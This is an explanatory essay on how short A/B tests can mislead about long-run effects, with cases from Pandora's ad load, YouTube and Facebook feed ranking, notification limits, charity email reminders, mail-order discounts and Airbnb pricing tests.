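Suppose a music service has Pandora's listeners and can sell every ad at the same price. Its ad income is then proportional to the number of ads per hour multiplied by the hours of listening:

a × (107.6 − 2.082a)

This is highest at about 26 ads an hour. With a short-run sensitivity one third as large, the best number would be about 74. Neither figure is usable, because no group in the experiment averaged more than about five ads an hour. But they show that the loss of listeners alone puts only a weak limit on ads. The price of ads is likely to limit them sooner, since a service usually has to accept a lower price per ad to sell more.

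The next table adds invented figures for ad income per hour, which grows by less with each extra ad. The listening figures use Pandora's 21-month line and, for a one-month test, a line one third as steep. Total income assumes an audience that would listen for 100 hours at Pandora's normal ad load.

| Ads per hour | Ad income per hour | Hours (one-month estimate) | Total income | Hours (21-month estimate) | Total income |
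|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.50¢ | 100.4 | $4.52 | 101.4 | $4.56 |
| 4 | 5.00¢ | 99.7 | $4.99 | 99.3 | $4.96 |
| 5 | 5.07¢ | 99.0 | $5.02 | 97.2 | $4.93 |

A manager who relies on the one-month test chooses five ads, while one who has the 21-month result chooses four. The fifth ad raises income per hour by 1.4%, but it reduces listening by 0.7% in the short run and 2.1% in the long run. Adding it therefore raises total income slightly at first and lowers it slightly in the long run. If the fifth ad had raised income per hour by 10%, both managers would have added it.

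Subscription income can change the answer again. At Pandora's rates, one more ad per hour brings in about 0.7 cents a month per listener in new subscriptions, before costs. If the average person listens for 10 hours a month, the fifth ad loses only about 0.4 cents in long-run ad income, so five ads per hour becomes the better choice.

Extra ads reach their full effect on subscriptions sooner than on listening. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024) analyzes a later Pandora experiment that varied the ad load of more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year. A six-month test would therefore measure the whole gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss of listening, which makes extra ads look better than they are.

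Giving everyone the same ad load also ignores differences between listeners. Goli, Reiley and Zhang used machine learning to estimate how different people respond to ads, then worked out what would happen if Pandora redistributed its ads accordingly. Subscription profits would rise by 7% with no fall in advertising profits. To gain as many subscribers with the same ad load for everyone, Pandora would have to play over 22% more ads. But redistributing the ads would leave listeners 2% worse off on average, and those most willing to pay seem to lose more. A company can therefore account for long-run effects and raise its profits while making the service worse for its audience.

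## Telling clickbait from content people value

Articles and videos can wear out an audience as easily as ads can. Social media feeds and video sites choose what to show partly by predicting what people will click, but people click before seeing the content. A click therefore measures how attractive the headline or picture was, not whether the article or video was any good.

In a 2021 account of its recommendation system, YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video that seems to show the match but only shows somebody in a bedroom talking about it. The next recommendation is no better, and the fan clicks through several more before finding real footage. A system that counts clicks would record all of these videos as successes, much as Bing's bug raised the number of searches by making searches fail.

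Suppose an editor tests two headlines by showing each to 1,000 people. "You won't believe what this mayor did" gets 100 clicks, and 20 of those readers are glad they clicked. "Mayor gives up salary to keep library open" gets 50 clicks, and 40 of those readers are glad. A system that maximizes clicks will choose the first headline, although it satisfies half as many readers as the second and disappoints 80 instead of 10.

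A feed makes the problem worse because its ranking also determines how many people see each headline. Facebook's El-Arini and Tang (2014) explained in *News Feed FYI* that posts with clickbait headlines got many clicks, so Facebook showed them to more people and placed them higher. But when Facebook surveyed its users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

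Publishers noticed what the ranking rewarded. Upworthy, a site that collected uplifting stories from around the web, became known for "curiosity gap" headlines, which hint at something surprising without revealing it. It published only a couple of hundred articles a month and ran extensive A/B tests to make each one spread as widely as possible (CJR, *Viral math*, 2014). Other sites quickly copied the style (Ingram, *Upworthy pivoted, and you'll never guess what happened next*, 2015). Even publishers who disliked such headlines had a reason to use them, because plainer ones would rank lower in the feed. An ordinary A/B test of the ranking cannot measure its effect on publishers' headlines, because both groups of users see articles from the same publishers.

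### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube chose its recommended videos by the number of clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared this to suggesting a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing. YouTube explained that year that the old system had rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks, and the post mentioned thumbnails that showed cleavage. The company began to rely more on watch time, for suggested videos in March 2012 and for search results in October. It also began to take into account what people watched after the suggested video.

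Views immediately fell by 20%, but the total time people spent watching rose, so the average view must have become at least 25% longer (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). A manager who judged the change by clicks alone would have reversed it.

The evidence for a long-run benefit is weaker. YouTube said that after the change its watch time continued to grow by 50% a year, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. But this figure has no control group, and online video was growing quickly anyway. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) credits the change with a long-term rise in retention. The paper draws on a workshop with experts from seven platforms, but its source for this claim is YouTube's 2021 account, which gives no retention figure. The 2012 change is good evidence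 that clicks and viewing time can move in opposite directions, but not that more people kept using YouTube.

### Two cases where the effect reversed

YouTube's later demotion of low-quality videos is better evidence of a long-run effect, because the company kept a holdout. In 2015 it noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's home pages and began to rank them lower. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5% three weeks after YouTube demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, but had risen above the holdout's by three months. YouTube reports a gain of 0.5% over two and a half months, presumably in the same test.

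Video makers may also have responded to the demotion, but their new videos would have been available to both groups. The recovery therefore probably came from the viewers, or from the system learning more about what they liked. YouTube has not published a margin of error or enough detail to tell these explanations apart.

Facebook tested some of its quality filters by switching them off for a random group of users. The biggest effect came from two filters, one against clickbait and one against ad farms, which are sites that exist mainly to show ads. After one month, people without the filters were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A normal two-week test would probably have led Facebook to remove the filters.

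The public evidence for this case is incomplete. The one-month figure comes from an internal Facebook document, and the two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how large the eventual loss was or when the gain disappeared. The test may also understate the filters' value, because Facebook kept them on for almost everyone else and publishers still had a reason to avoid clickbait. If Facebook had removed the filters for everyone, publishers would probably have written more of it.

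Low-quality posts attract clicks immediately, but people change their visiting habits slowly. The experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues think short tests usually get the direction of an effect right, but they named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions.

### Facebook's rules against clickbait and what happened to publishers

In August 2014, Facebook announced two ways to recognize clickbait from users' behavior. If people tended to click on a link and come straight back, Facebook would rank it lower. It would do the same if many people clicked but few liked the post, commented on it or shared it.

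In 2016 Facebook added two more rules. The April rule took into account how long people spent reading, but only up to a threshold, so that long articles would not get an unfair advantage (Fortune, 2016). For the August rule, Facebook's staff had classified tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait because they withheld information that readers needed to understand the subject or exaggerated what the article contained. eWeek's *Facebook Adjusts Algorithm to Block Clickbait Headlines in News Feeds* describes the resulting filter, which looked for phrases common in such headlines. Ingram (2016), in *You'll Never Guess What Facebook Is Doing to Reduce Clickbait*, counted this as the fourth or fifth attempt in two years. In a 2017 update, Facebook treated withholding and exaggeration as separate signals and assessed each post individually, according to Nieman Lab.

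Upworthy's decline began too early to be the result of these rules. According to company figures in NPR's *Upworthy Was One of the Hottest Sites Ever* (2017), monthly visitors fell from a peak of 87 million to 68 million in December 2013, 49 million in January 2014 and about 20 million in November 2014. More than half of the fall came before the August 2014 announcement.

NPR attributes the decline to other changes that Facebook began making to its feed around November 2013. Digiday was less sure at the time, because the share of Upworthy's traffic that came from Facebook stayed about the same between December and January. If Facebook alone had cut Upworthy's traffic, that share should have fallen. Digiday suggested that readers might be tiring of clickbait. Upworthy's co-founder Eli Pariser blamed his own company, according to the Benton Institute's *Upworthy's Traffic Is Still Headed Down.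 Blame Us, Not Facebook, Says Upworthy* (2014). Upworthy may have worn out its readers, but this can't be confirmed from its traffic figures because so much else changed at the same time.

*Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) uses a better comparison to study a similar Facebook rule, which demoted "engagement bait" (posts that ask people to like, comment or share). It compares Facebook with Twitter before and after the change. Recently established news sites lost visits from Facebook, and there was some evidence that sites with more internet expertise recovered faster. People also logged off Facebook less, relative to Twitter, which is consistent with a better feed. However, Twitter may have changed for unrelated reasons, and the sites that recovered faster may have either improved their posts or found a way around the rule.

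Facebook also kept paying some of the publishers it was trying to discourage. MIT Technology Review (2021) found that Facebook and Google were paying millions of dollars in ad money to clickbait operations around the world, so clickbait can remain profitable even if a platform ranks it lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis of the 20 most-viewed links and posts that Facebook published in 2021 and 2022, in which 60% to 80% of the posts failed basic quality checks, for example because they came from anonymous accounts or copied other people's work.

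### Ranking by behavior still keeps people longer

These failures might suggest that a feed should ignore behavior and show the newest posts first. Several platforms have tested such chronological feeds, and people used them less. Cunningham and colleagues collected the public results:

| Service | Length of comparison | Effect of a chronological or nearly chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, reported in 2018 | 10 days | 3% less time spent, and still falling |
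| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | 20% less time spent |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | 10% less time spent |
| Twitter, holdout begun in 2016 | Several years | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

Time spent and posts seen are not the same as retention, but several platforms told the workshop that their own long-running tests also found substantially lower retention with chronological feeds, and that it stayed lower for months or years. In these comparisons, the short-run gain from ranking by predicted engagement did not later become a loss.

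The tests do not show that engagement ranking works well on its own, because the normal feeds also used quality filters and many other signals. In the 2020 tests, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Those filters may be part of the reason people used the normal feed more. The tests also covered only viewers, so they could not measure how publishers would behave if everyone had a chronological feed.

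The failures of YouTube and Facebook therefore came from the particular signals they relied on, not from ranking by behavior in general. The workshop's participants thought that actions requiring more time, effort or intention, such as writing a long comment, saving a post or following its author, were usually better signs of retention. The browsing service in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* fits this pattern. Shallow browsing was often misleading there, but saving items was a good sign that someone was about to move from low to sustained higher use. This is a correlation, so getting more people to save items would not necessarily make them return.

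### When people click on what they say they do not want

People may behave one way in the moment and want something else on reflection. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the tweets that the engagement ranking chose for each user with those in a reverse-chronological feed, and asked users about both. The ranking showed more emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets it chose.

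This is compatible with people spending more time on engagement-ranked feeds. A feed also contains sports, jokes and news from friends, and good choices there may outweigh bad ones in politics. Many participants in the workshop had found that content with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, and some found this relationship stronger for political and health content. In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked political and health posts differently.

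YouTube disputes that low-quality content is generally more engaging. In 2021, it argued that videos claiming the Earth is flat get far fewer views on average than videos saying it is round. But YouTube had been demoting flat-Earth videos since 2019, which would reduce their views even if people found them engaging. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts as they get closer to breaking the rules, even when they later say they dislike them. Both claims could be true, since the two sites have different audiences and the claims are about somewhat different kinds of content.

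When Milli and colleagues explored ranking posts by what people say they want, this ranking reduced angry, partisan and hostile content. But it could also show people more posts that agreed with their existing views, perhaps because people who ask for fewer insults also want less disagreement.

### Better signals and how people game them

The simplest fix is to measure what readers do after they click. Time spent can help identify misleading headlines, because disappointed readers leave quickly. But when Facebook adopted such a rule in 2014, Digiday pointed out that it might penalize publishers who deliver the news efficiently. For example, a reader who leaves after five seconds may have found the football score they wanted.

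Creators also change their work to suit watch-time metrics. In 2012 YouTube heard that some were making videos shorter so that viewers would watch a larger share, while others were making them longer to collect more minutes. The company said neither would necessarily help, because it was trying to lengthen the whole viewing session. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that the company's critics argued watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Watch time can distinguish a misleading thumbnail from a video people finish, but it can't show whether they enjoyed or regretted the time they spent watching.

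Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, tried to separate useful clicks from wasted ones. They define "tolerance" as continuing with an item for a while despite realizing that one does not want it. In their surveys, 59% of people said they felt frustrated or felt their time had been wasted after spending a lot of time on such items, and 70% said they would eventually leave a platform that kept recommending them. The respondents came from a Chinese software developers' site, and saying they would leave is weak evidence that they would.

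The researchers' field test is stronger evidence. On a video service with millions of users, they trained the recommendation system to treat signs of tolerance, such as watching much less of a video than usual, differently from real interest. This raised the share of people who returned the next day by up to 0.67%, with smaller gains from other versions. The result covers only next-day return. These signs are also imperfect, since a shopper who clicks on a product without buying may be making a useful comparison.

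A platform can also ask people directly what they value. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so YouTube trains a program to predict their ratings. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported that such predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions this weak can still help a platform that makes billions of choices, but they will often be wrong about a particular person and video.

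Surveys helped Meta better predict which videos would interest people on Reels, Facebook's short-video service. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) compared the company's earlier rules for guessing people's interests with survey answers. When the rules identified a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the surveys raised this to 63.2%. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, ranking with the new model raised total engagement by 5.2% and reduced low survey ratings by 6.84%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure.

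Some questions about a video predict whether people will return better than others. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three: whether the video was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched their interests, and whether they were likely to return for more posts like it. A program that used only past behavior and other background information correctly predicted whether people would return the next day 78% of the time. Adding the answer to either of the first two questions made no significant difference, but adding the answer to the question about returning raised accuracy to 83%.

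The interest survey can still help a platform choose better videos for each person, even if an answer about one video doesn't predict who will come back. The question about returning may also partly measure habit, since someone who opens the app every day is likely to say they will be back. Bakhshi and colleagues controlled for 28 days of past activity, which should remove much of this effect but perhaps not all.

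When they used predicted answers to this question in the ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36%, and people chose "not interested" 2.6% less often. In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that surveys about individual items improved retention. The two Meta studies now provide some, but Bakhshi and colleagues say their study does not establish longer-run effects.

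Creators can influence surveys too. Bergen and Shaw describe loyal fans who give their favorite stars high ratings, and viewers who coordinate to give low ones. A platform can limit this by randomly choosing whom to ask and about which item, so a group of fans cannot all volunteer to rate the same video. However, Meta's survey models use predictions of ordinary engagement as inputs. A creator who persuades people to press "like" may therefore raise a video's predicted satisfaction without making anyone more satisfied.

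Surveys also miss harms that viewers don't notice. As YouTube points out, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Platforms therefore use quality scores that don't depend on who is watching. These scores come from human raters, programs trained on the raters' judgments, or fixed rules. A publisher can use new wording to evade a simple rule such as Facebook's list of clickbait phrases.

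A website's track record is harder to fake. Facebook has scored websites partly by how many visitors they attract from elsewhere, so a site that depends on Facebook clicks scores badly. An honest new site may also score badly because it has few other visitors. Some platforms favor posts that appeal to many different kinds of people, which makes it harder for a small group of similar fans to push a post up the feed. In an internal study of comments in 2020, Facebook found that comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality.

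Complaints are also a useful signal, but people make few of them. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when it used clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike, users' survey ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral posts became 8% to 10% less common. People can abuse this signal by reporting or blocking posts they want to hide from others, so some platforms limit how much these actions count or give less weight to people whose reports have proved unreliable.

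A platform still has to decide how much weight to give each signal. The full ranking formula often has hundreds of terms, and Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to find the weights that maximize retention. Testing many combinations would require many large, long experiments. Past records offer more data but can mislead, as Pandora's did.

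## Deciding how often to message people and when to discount

Even good content can wear people out if it comes too often. One more notification or email costs almost nothing to send, so a company that counts only clicks will usually send it. But the person may later mute the app or leave the mailing list, and then the company can no longer reach them. Discounts carry a different risk, because a customer who uses one today might otherwise have paid full price next month.

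### Notifications and badges over a year

In a test lasting more than a year, Facebook sent one group of people fewer notifications, letting through only the relevant ones. Sigerson and colleagues report that this group spent less time on Facebook than the control group at first, but more after a year. A short test would have been misleading, as it would have been for Facebook's clickbait filters.

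Sigerson and colleagues do not report the size of either change. The filter reduced the number of notifications and made them more relevant, so the test can't show which of the two helped. People may have left on notifications they would otherwise have muted, or they may have learned that Facebook's notifications were worth opening.

The image-sharing site Pinterest found no such reversal when it tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new. The badge raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after the test began, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. A short test would have overstated the benefit almost threefold but still led to the right decision. In First Round Review's *The Tenets of A/B Testing from Duolingo’s Master Growth Hacker*, Gina Gotthilf of the language app Duolingo credits a similar red dot with a 6% increase in daily users. If that gain shrank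 by the same proportion as Pinterest's, about 2% would remain.

### Counting only the visits a notification adds

Instagram used to decide whether to send a daily digest of new stories by predicting whether the person would click on it. In an engineering post, Meta explains that this raised the click rate, but many of the digests went to people who used Instagram so much that they would have seen the stories anyway. Instagram therefore dropped half of the eligible notifications at random and used the results to train a model that predicts the activity each one adds:

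added activity = chance of being active if sent − chance of being active if not sent

Suppose Ana has a 40% chance of clicking on the digest and Ben has a 10% chance. Ana has a 96% chance of opening Instagram today if she gets the digest and a 95% chance if she doesn't. For Ben, the figures are 36% and 30%. (These numbers are invented.) A system that uses predicted clicks to decide who gets the notification will send it to Ana, but sending it to Ben would add six times as much activity.

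With the new model, Instagram sent substantially fewer digests, and engagement did not decline. Meta gives no figures and does not say how long the test lasted, so this result is weaker evidence about long-term effects than Facebook's year-long experiment.

Pinterest also accounts for the chance that someone will unsubscribe. Eugene Yan's *Push Notifications* describes how Pinterest randomly assigned each person a maximum number of notifications per week, then trained its model on this maximum instead of the number the person received. People who unsubscribe early in the week receive few notifications because they have left, so an analyst using the number received might conclude that sending more keeps people subscribed.

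For each possible number of notifications, Pinterest estimates:

expected activity = (chance of unsubscribing × activity after unsubscribing) + (chance of staying subscribed × activity while subscribed)

Pinterest's notification system measures people's activity in the fifth week after they unsubscribe, when they have had time to settle into new habits. The system reduced the number of notifications by 6% to 24%, while click-through rate rose by 11% to 31% and measures of site engagement rose by 1% to 3%. The most active people got fewer emails and used Pinterest about as much as before, while less active people got more emails and used it more.

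Twitter waited two months before recording the outcome of a notification limit, because people may open many notifications at first and then stop responding. It weighed logins against the number of people who still accepted notifications. According to Yan, daily users rose by 0.62% on iPhones and 0.39% on Android phones, with no significant drop in the number of people Twitter could reach. Facebook predicts how likely someone is to turn off push notifications, according to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*.

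Repetition can reduce response even if the number of notifications stays the same. Duolingo's system lowers the score of a message template that a person has recently received, then lets the score recover over time. This raised daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a related problem. Someone who had recently clicked on stories might get notifications only about stories, even if they also liked videos. Instagram now considers variety as well as predicted engagement.

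### What a reminder cost a charity

Fundraising emails let researchers compare, in money, the immediate gain from a message with the loss of subscribers. *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016) describes an experiment with the Danish charity DanChurchAid, which emailed 17,391 past donors in 2013. A random half also got a reminder a week later, unless they had already given or unsubscribed.

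The share of people who gave was 0.35% without the reminder and 0.53% with it. The difference was only 16 donors, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the reminder had no effect. The share who unsubscribed rose from 2.14% to 3.67%, which is very unlikely to be chance. The charity lost about eight subscribers for every extra donor.

Whether this was a bad trade depends on how much the lost subscribers would have given. Damgaard and Gravert compared people's donations before and after the campaign and found that giving fell by 0.62 kroner a month more among those who unsubscribed. The margin of error is much larger than the estimate, so the true loss could be zero or several times as large. If the loss lasts for the rest of a donor's life, each unsubscription costs the charity about 230 kroner at a discount rate of 2% a year, or about 75 kroner at 10%. (A higher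 discount rate gives less weight to future donations.)

The researchers applied these estimates to an ordinary email from a second experiment in 2015. It raised 1.38 kroner per person, and about 0.5% of people unsubscribed. At a discount rate of 10%, the charity gained 1.00 krone ($0.18) per person after subtracting the expected loss of future donations. At 2%, it gained 0.25 kroner.

The same calculation gives a worse result for the 2013 reminder, which raised only 0.42 kroner more per person and increased unsubscriptions by 1.53 percentage points. The expected future loss is about 3.5 kroner at a discount rate of 2% and 1.15 kroner at 10%, so the reminder lost money at either rate. But the 0.42 kroner is also an imprecise estimate, and some people who unsubscribed after the reminder might have done so after the charity's next email anyway.

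The second experiment suggests that the timing of unsubscriptions can be misleading. DanChurchAid told one group that it would send only one email in the next three months, instead of the usual one a month. Unsubscriptions were lower in this group than in the control group (44 compared with 71), and donations did not change. But when the next email arrived a month later, 90 people in this group unsubscribed, compared with 70 in the control group. Over the two emails, 134 people in this group unsubscribed, compared with 141 in the control group. The promise may have mostly delayed unsubscriptions, although the difference after the second email was not statistically significant.

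### A rule for the extra message

The charity's calculation can be turned into a general rule. An extra message is worth sending if:

immediate gain > extra chance of losing the channel × remaining value of the channel

The immediate gain includes only purchases or donations that the message caused. The remaining value is how much more the recipient would buy or give because of all later messages.

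Suppose a shop sends two notifications a week, which together add about 39 cents of profit a month per person. Each month, 2% of people mute the app or become unreachable for other reasons, so the shop can reach each person for 50 months on average, which is worth about $20 in profit. The next table uses invented numbers to show whether each weekly notification is worth sending.

| Notification in the week | Immediate gain | Extra chance of losing the channel | Expected loss | Net result |
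|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0¢ | 0.05% | 1.0¢ | +5.0¢ |
| Second | 3.0¢ | 0.10% | 2.0¢ | +1.0¢ |
| Third | 1.5¢ | 0.20% | 4.0¢ | −2.5¢ |

The shop should stop at two messages. If it always sends the third, it earns about 46 cents a month per person at first, but it loses 2.9% of its audience each month instead of 2%. The value of the channel falls from about $20 to $16 per person.

An optimizer that counts only the next 30 days of profit values the channel at about 39 cents. At that value, the expected loss from the third notification is less than a tenth of a cent, so the optimizer sends it.

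To apply the rule, the shop must also estimate how many sales the message only brings forward. If half of the purchases after the second notification would have happened later anyway, the notification's gain falls to 1.5 cents, which is less than the expected loss. The shop also loses money if people who stay become less attentive. If a notification reduces the value of all later ones by 0.1%, the shop loses another 2 cents.

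Game companies face a similar choice when they push players to spend more. The experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues named "hyper monetization" in games as one of the cases where a short-run gain more often becomes a long-run loss, because players leave. They cite no public experiment, so it is unclear how often this happens or how much companies lose. To apply the rule, a game company would need to measure how much a player is still worth and how much an offer raises the chance of quitting. If a player is worth another $60 (an invented figure), an aggressive offer that earns an extra $1 loses money once it raises that chance by more than about 1.7 percentage points.

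### Discounts and sales that would have happened anyway

A discount can move sales to an earlier date without adding to the total, which is called pull-forward. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 pairs of running shoes a month. It cuts the price in March and sells 140, then sells 70 in April and 90 in May at the normal price. A test that ends in March shows 40% more sales, but the three-month total is 300, the same as without the discount. The shop earned less from the same number of shoes, although its customers are no less willing to buy from it.

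Sales can fall after a discount for other reasons. *Long-Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New Versus Established Customers* (Anderson and Simester, 2004) reports three experiments with a mail-order company whose products resembled books or software. Randomly chosen households received either a catalog with ordinary discounts or one with much deeper discounts on some items. All the buyers then received the same later catalogs.

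The first experiment covered 56,466 established customers. The deeper discounts raised the share who bought from 2.02% to 3.19%, and the average number of items per buyer from 1.59 to 2.14. Over the next 28 months, however, people who had bought at the deeper discounts ordered an average of 6.89 items, compared with 7.67 for other buyers, and chose cheaper ones. They spent an average of $585 in that period, about 20% less than the $734 the other buyers spent.

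The buyers ordered more items at first and fewer later, but pull-forward (buying sooner what they would have bought later) probably doesn't fully explain this. Customers bought about every 48 weeks on average, so pull-forward should have mostly ended after the first year. The shortfall in items was 13% in that year and still 8% afterwards.

Most of the shortfall arose because the deeper discounts attracted people who had previously ordered less often. When Anderson and Simester adjusted for past purchases, the gap in the number of items bought later shrank from 10.8% to 1.4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Pull-forward seemed to account for only about 2.5 percentage points of the original gap, also not statistically significant.

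The discounts did seem to change what people were willing to pay. Even after the adjustment, customers who had bought at the deeper discounts paid $10.75 less per item in later orders. The effect was strongest among those who had previously bought expensive items, and they also became more likely to choose items on sale. A company that counts only later purchases would miss this loss.

Deeper discounts had the opposite effect on new customers, who went on to buy more. In the second experiment, those who first bought at the deeper discounts later ordered 1.82 items on average, compared with 1.59 for other new customers. This difference could easily be chance, but the increase was clearer in the third experiment, from 0.99 to 1.33. The deeper discounts also brought in more new customers in both experiments.

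Anderson and Simester suggest that new customers learned something favorable about the company's quality or prices, while established customers already knew what to expect. In the first experiment, people who had bought rarely and not recently also ordered more after the deeper discounts, which supports this explanation. But the company had no earlier purchase records for the new customers, so Anderson and Simester could not adjust for differences between the buyers. They also note that earlier studies of groceries disagreed on whether the long-run effects of promotions were negative, positive or absent.

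To learn whether a discount pays overall, a company has to compare everyone who received each catalog, including people who did not buy from it. Comparing only the buyers can make a discount look harmful just because it attracted extra, less committed customers.

### Why an Airbnb price test can point the wrong way

A price test can also give the wrong answer even when customers haven't changed. Airbnb advises hosts on nightly prices, and the best price depends on the lead time, the number of days left before the stay. Le and Deng (2023), in *The Price is Right*, show how this dependence can reverse a test's result, an error they call lead-day bias.

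In one example, an existing pricing system always charges $100 for a room on the night of May 1. A new system charges $150 at first and drops the price to $100 later. After three weeks of testing in February, the existing system has sold three rooms for $300 and the new one has sold one room for $150, so the new system seems to reduce revenue by 50%. By May 1, though, the existing system has sold one more room and the new one has sold three more at $100. The final totals are $400 and $450, so the new system raises revenue by 12.5%.

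The test is flawed because it counts revenue on the day of booking, which favors whichever system sells rooms sooner. Also, when a test begins, the old system has already sold many rooms for the coming weeks, perhaps including the most desirable ones. The new system has to sell the rest, at prices that may only make sense if it had been in use from the start.

A real Airbnb test from December 2021 to April 2022 showed both problems. The new system recommended prices about 2% higher far in advance and cut them sharply as the stay approached. Its revenue improved relative to the control group's as the stay got closer. It also did better for nights in March than for nights in January, because the old system had sold fewer of the March nights before the test began.

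Le and Deng recommend testing new prices only on nights far enough ahead that few guests have already booked them, then following those nights until guests can no longer book them. Starting the test 120 days before the first night would avoid almost all earlier bookings, but a shorter gap is often enough because most guests book within two months of their stay. Airbnb can start a test for April nights while another test covers March nights.

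Waiting does not solve every problem with price tests. Airbnb listings compete for the same guests, so if Airbnb lowers the price of half of them, the cheaper listings may take bookings from the other half. The test would count these bookings as a gain, but that gain would disappear if every listing became cheaper. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) studied this error using a model based on Airbnb data from major US cities. In every market it examined, a test that randomizes listings could get the direction of the effect on profit wrong. The model does not show how often Airbnb has made this mistake.

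### Telling fatigue, pull-forward and measurement errors apart

In the first weeks, all of these problems can look like an early gain or loss that shrinks. The most useful check is a post-period like Google's, in which everyone originally assigned to either group gets the same messages or prices.

| Explanation | What the company should see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The exposed group responds less to the same message, or more of its members are unreachable | Send both groups the same message; count mutes and unsubscriptions |
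| Pull-forward | Purchases fall below the control group's, then recover | Add up all purchases over at least one full buying cycle |
| Different buyers | People who bought in the two groups already differed before the test | Compare everyone assigned, and check past purchases |
| Lead-day bias | The result changes as the date of the stay approaches | Count only nights that one system priced from the start and that have now passed |
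| Competition between groups | One group gains at the other's expense | Change prices in whole markets and compare them with other markets |

A shop that emails a discount every week may bring some sales forward, teach customers to wait for the next discount and lose subscribers at the same time. If purchases dip after the discounts stop and then recover, but the shop can still reach fewer people, pull-forward explains the dip and the loss of subscribers is a separate, lasting effect. If people keep buying as often but only at sale prices, the number of orders will return to normal while revenue stays lower.

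## Predicting long-run effects from short tests

Most companies cannot follow every change for months, so they need to know how often a change that helps in the first weeks hurts later, or the reverse. In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues, a group of 25 from universities and companies such as Netflix, Meta and Pinterest, published the most direct answer so far. Most participants in their workshop did not consider these sign reversals a common problem. They named three cases where reversals are more likely: changes to signals of content quality or relevance, aggressive charging in games, and price tests with lead-day bias.

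Only the first two cases involve an audience that changes its behavior. In the last case, Airbnb's early results can point the wrong way even if guests learn nothing, because the test counts revenue on the day of booking.

### The evidence that reversals are rare

The largest published comparison comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 A/B tests of personalization algorithms, with 1,098 changed versions in total. They predicted each version's average effect over 63 days from the first 14 days of data, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. The two led to the same statistical conclusion (a significant gain, a significant loss or neither) about 95% of the time.

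However, about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. The two-week predictions also identified only 65% of the versions that had a significant gain after 63 days. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched after two weeks, 79% had a significant gain after 63 days. The rest had no significant effect, so none were significantly harmful.

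Zhang and colleagues argue that short tests are still the better choice. Netflix would need about 1.54 times as many short tests to find as many improvements (1 / 0.65), but it could run up to four times as many. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that the additional ideas are as good as the earlier ones.

A novelty effect occurs when people try a feature because it is new and then lose interest. A primacy effect occurs when a change slows down experienced users until they get used to it. In 2012, Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft reported that they could not find one experiment in which either effect had turned a significant gain into a significant loss, or the reverse. More often, significant gains grew and significant losses got worse.

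Many apparent trends in the first few days, and some supposed reversals in the first week, were also due to chance. In one of Microsoft's A/A tests, where both groups got the same treatment, the difference began below zero and rose every day, as if people were learning to like a new feature. Even when a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that would contain 95% of results after 21 days.

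### Why the true rate is uncertain

Netflix's 63-day average includes the 14 days that the researchers used for the prediction, which makes agreement more likely. Suppose a change raises use by 1% for 14 days and then lowers it by 0.2% for 49 days. The average effect is still positive:

(14 × 1% − 49 × 0.2%) / 63 = +0.07%

The two-month average is positive even though use has been below the control group's for seven weeks. The average would be negative only if the later weekly loss were more than 29% of the early weekly gain.

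Two months may also be too short. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos took up to three months to show a benefit, and Facebook's published results for its notification and clickbait filters are from one and two years after the tests began.

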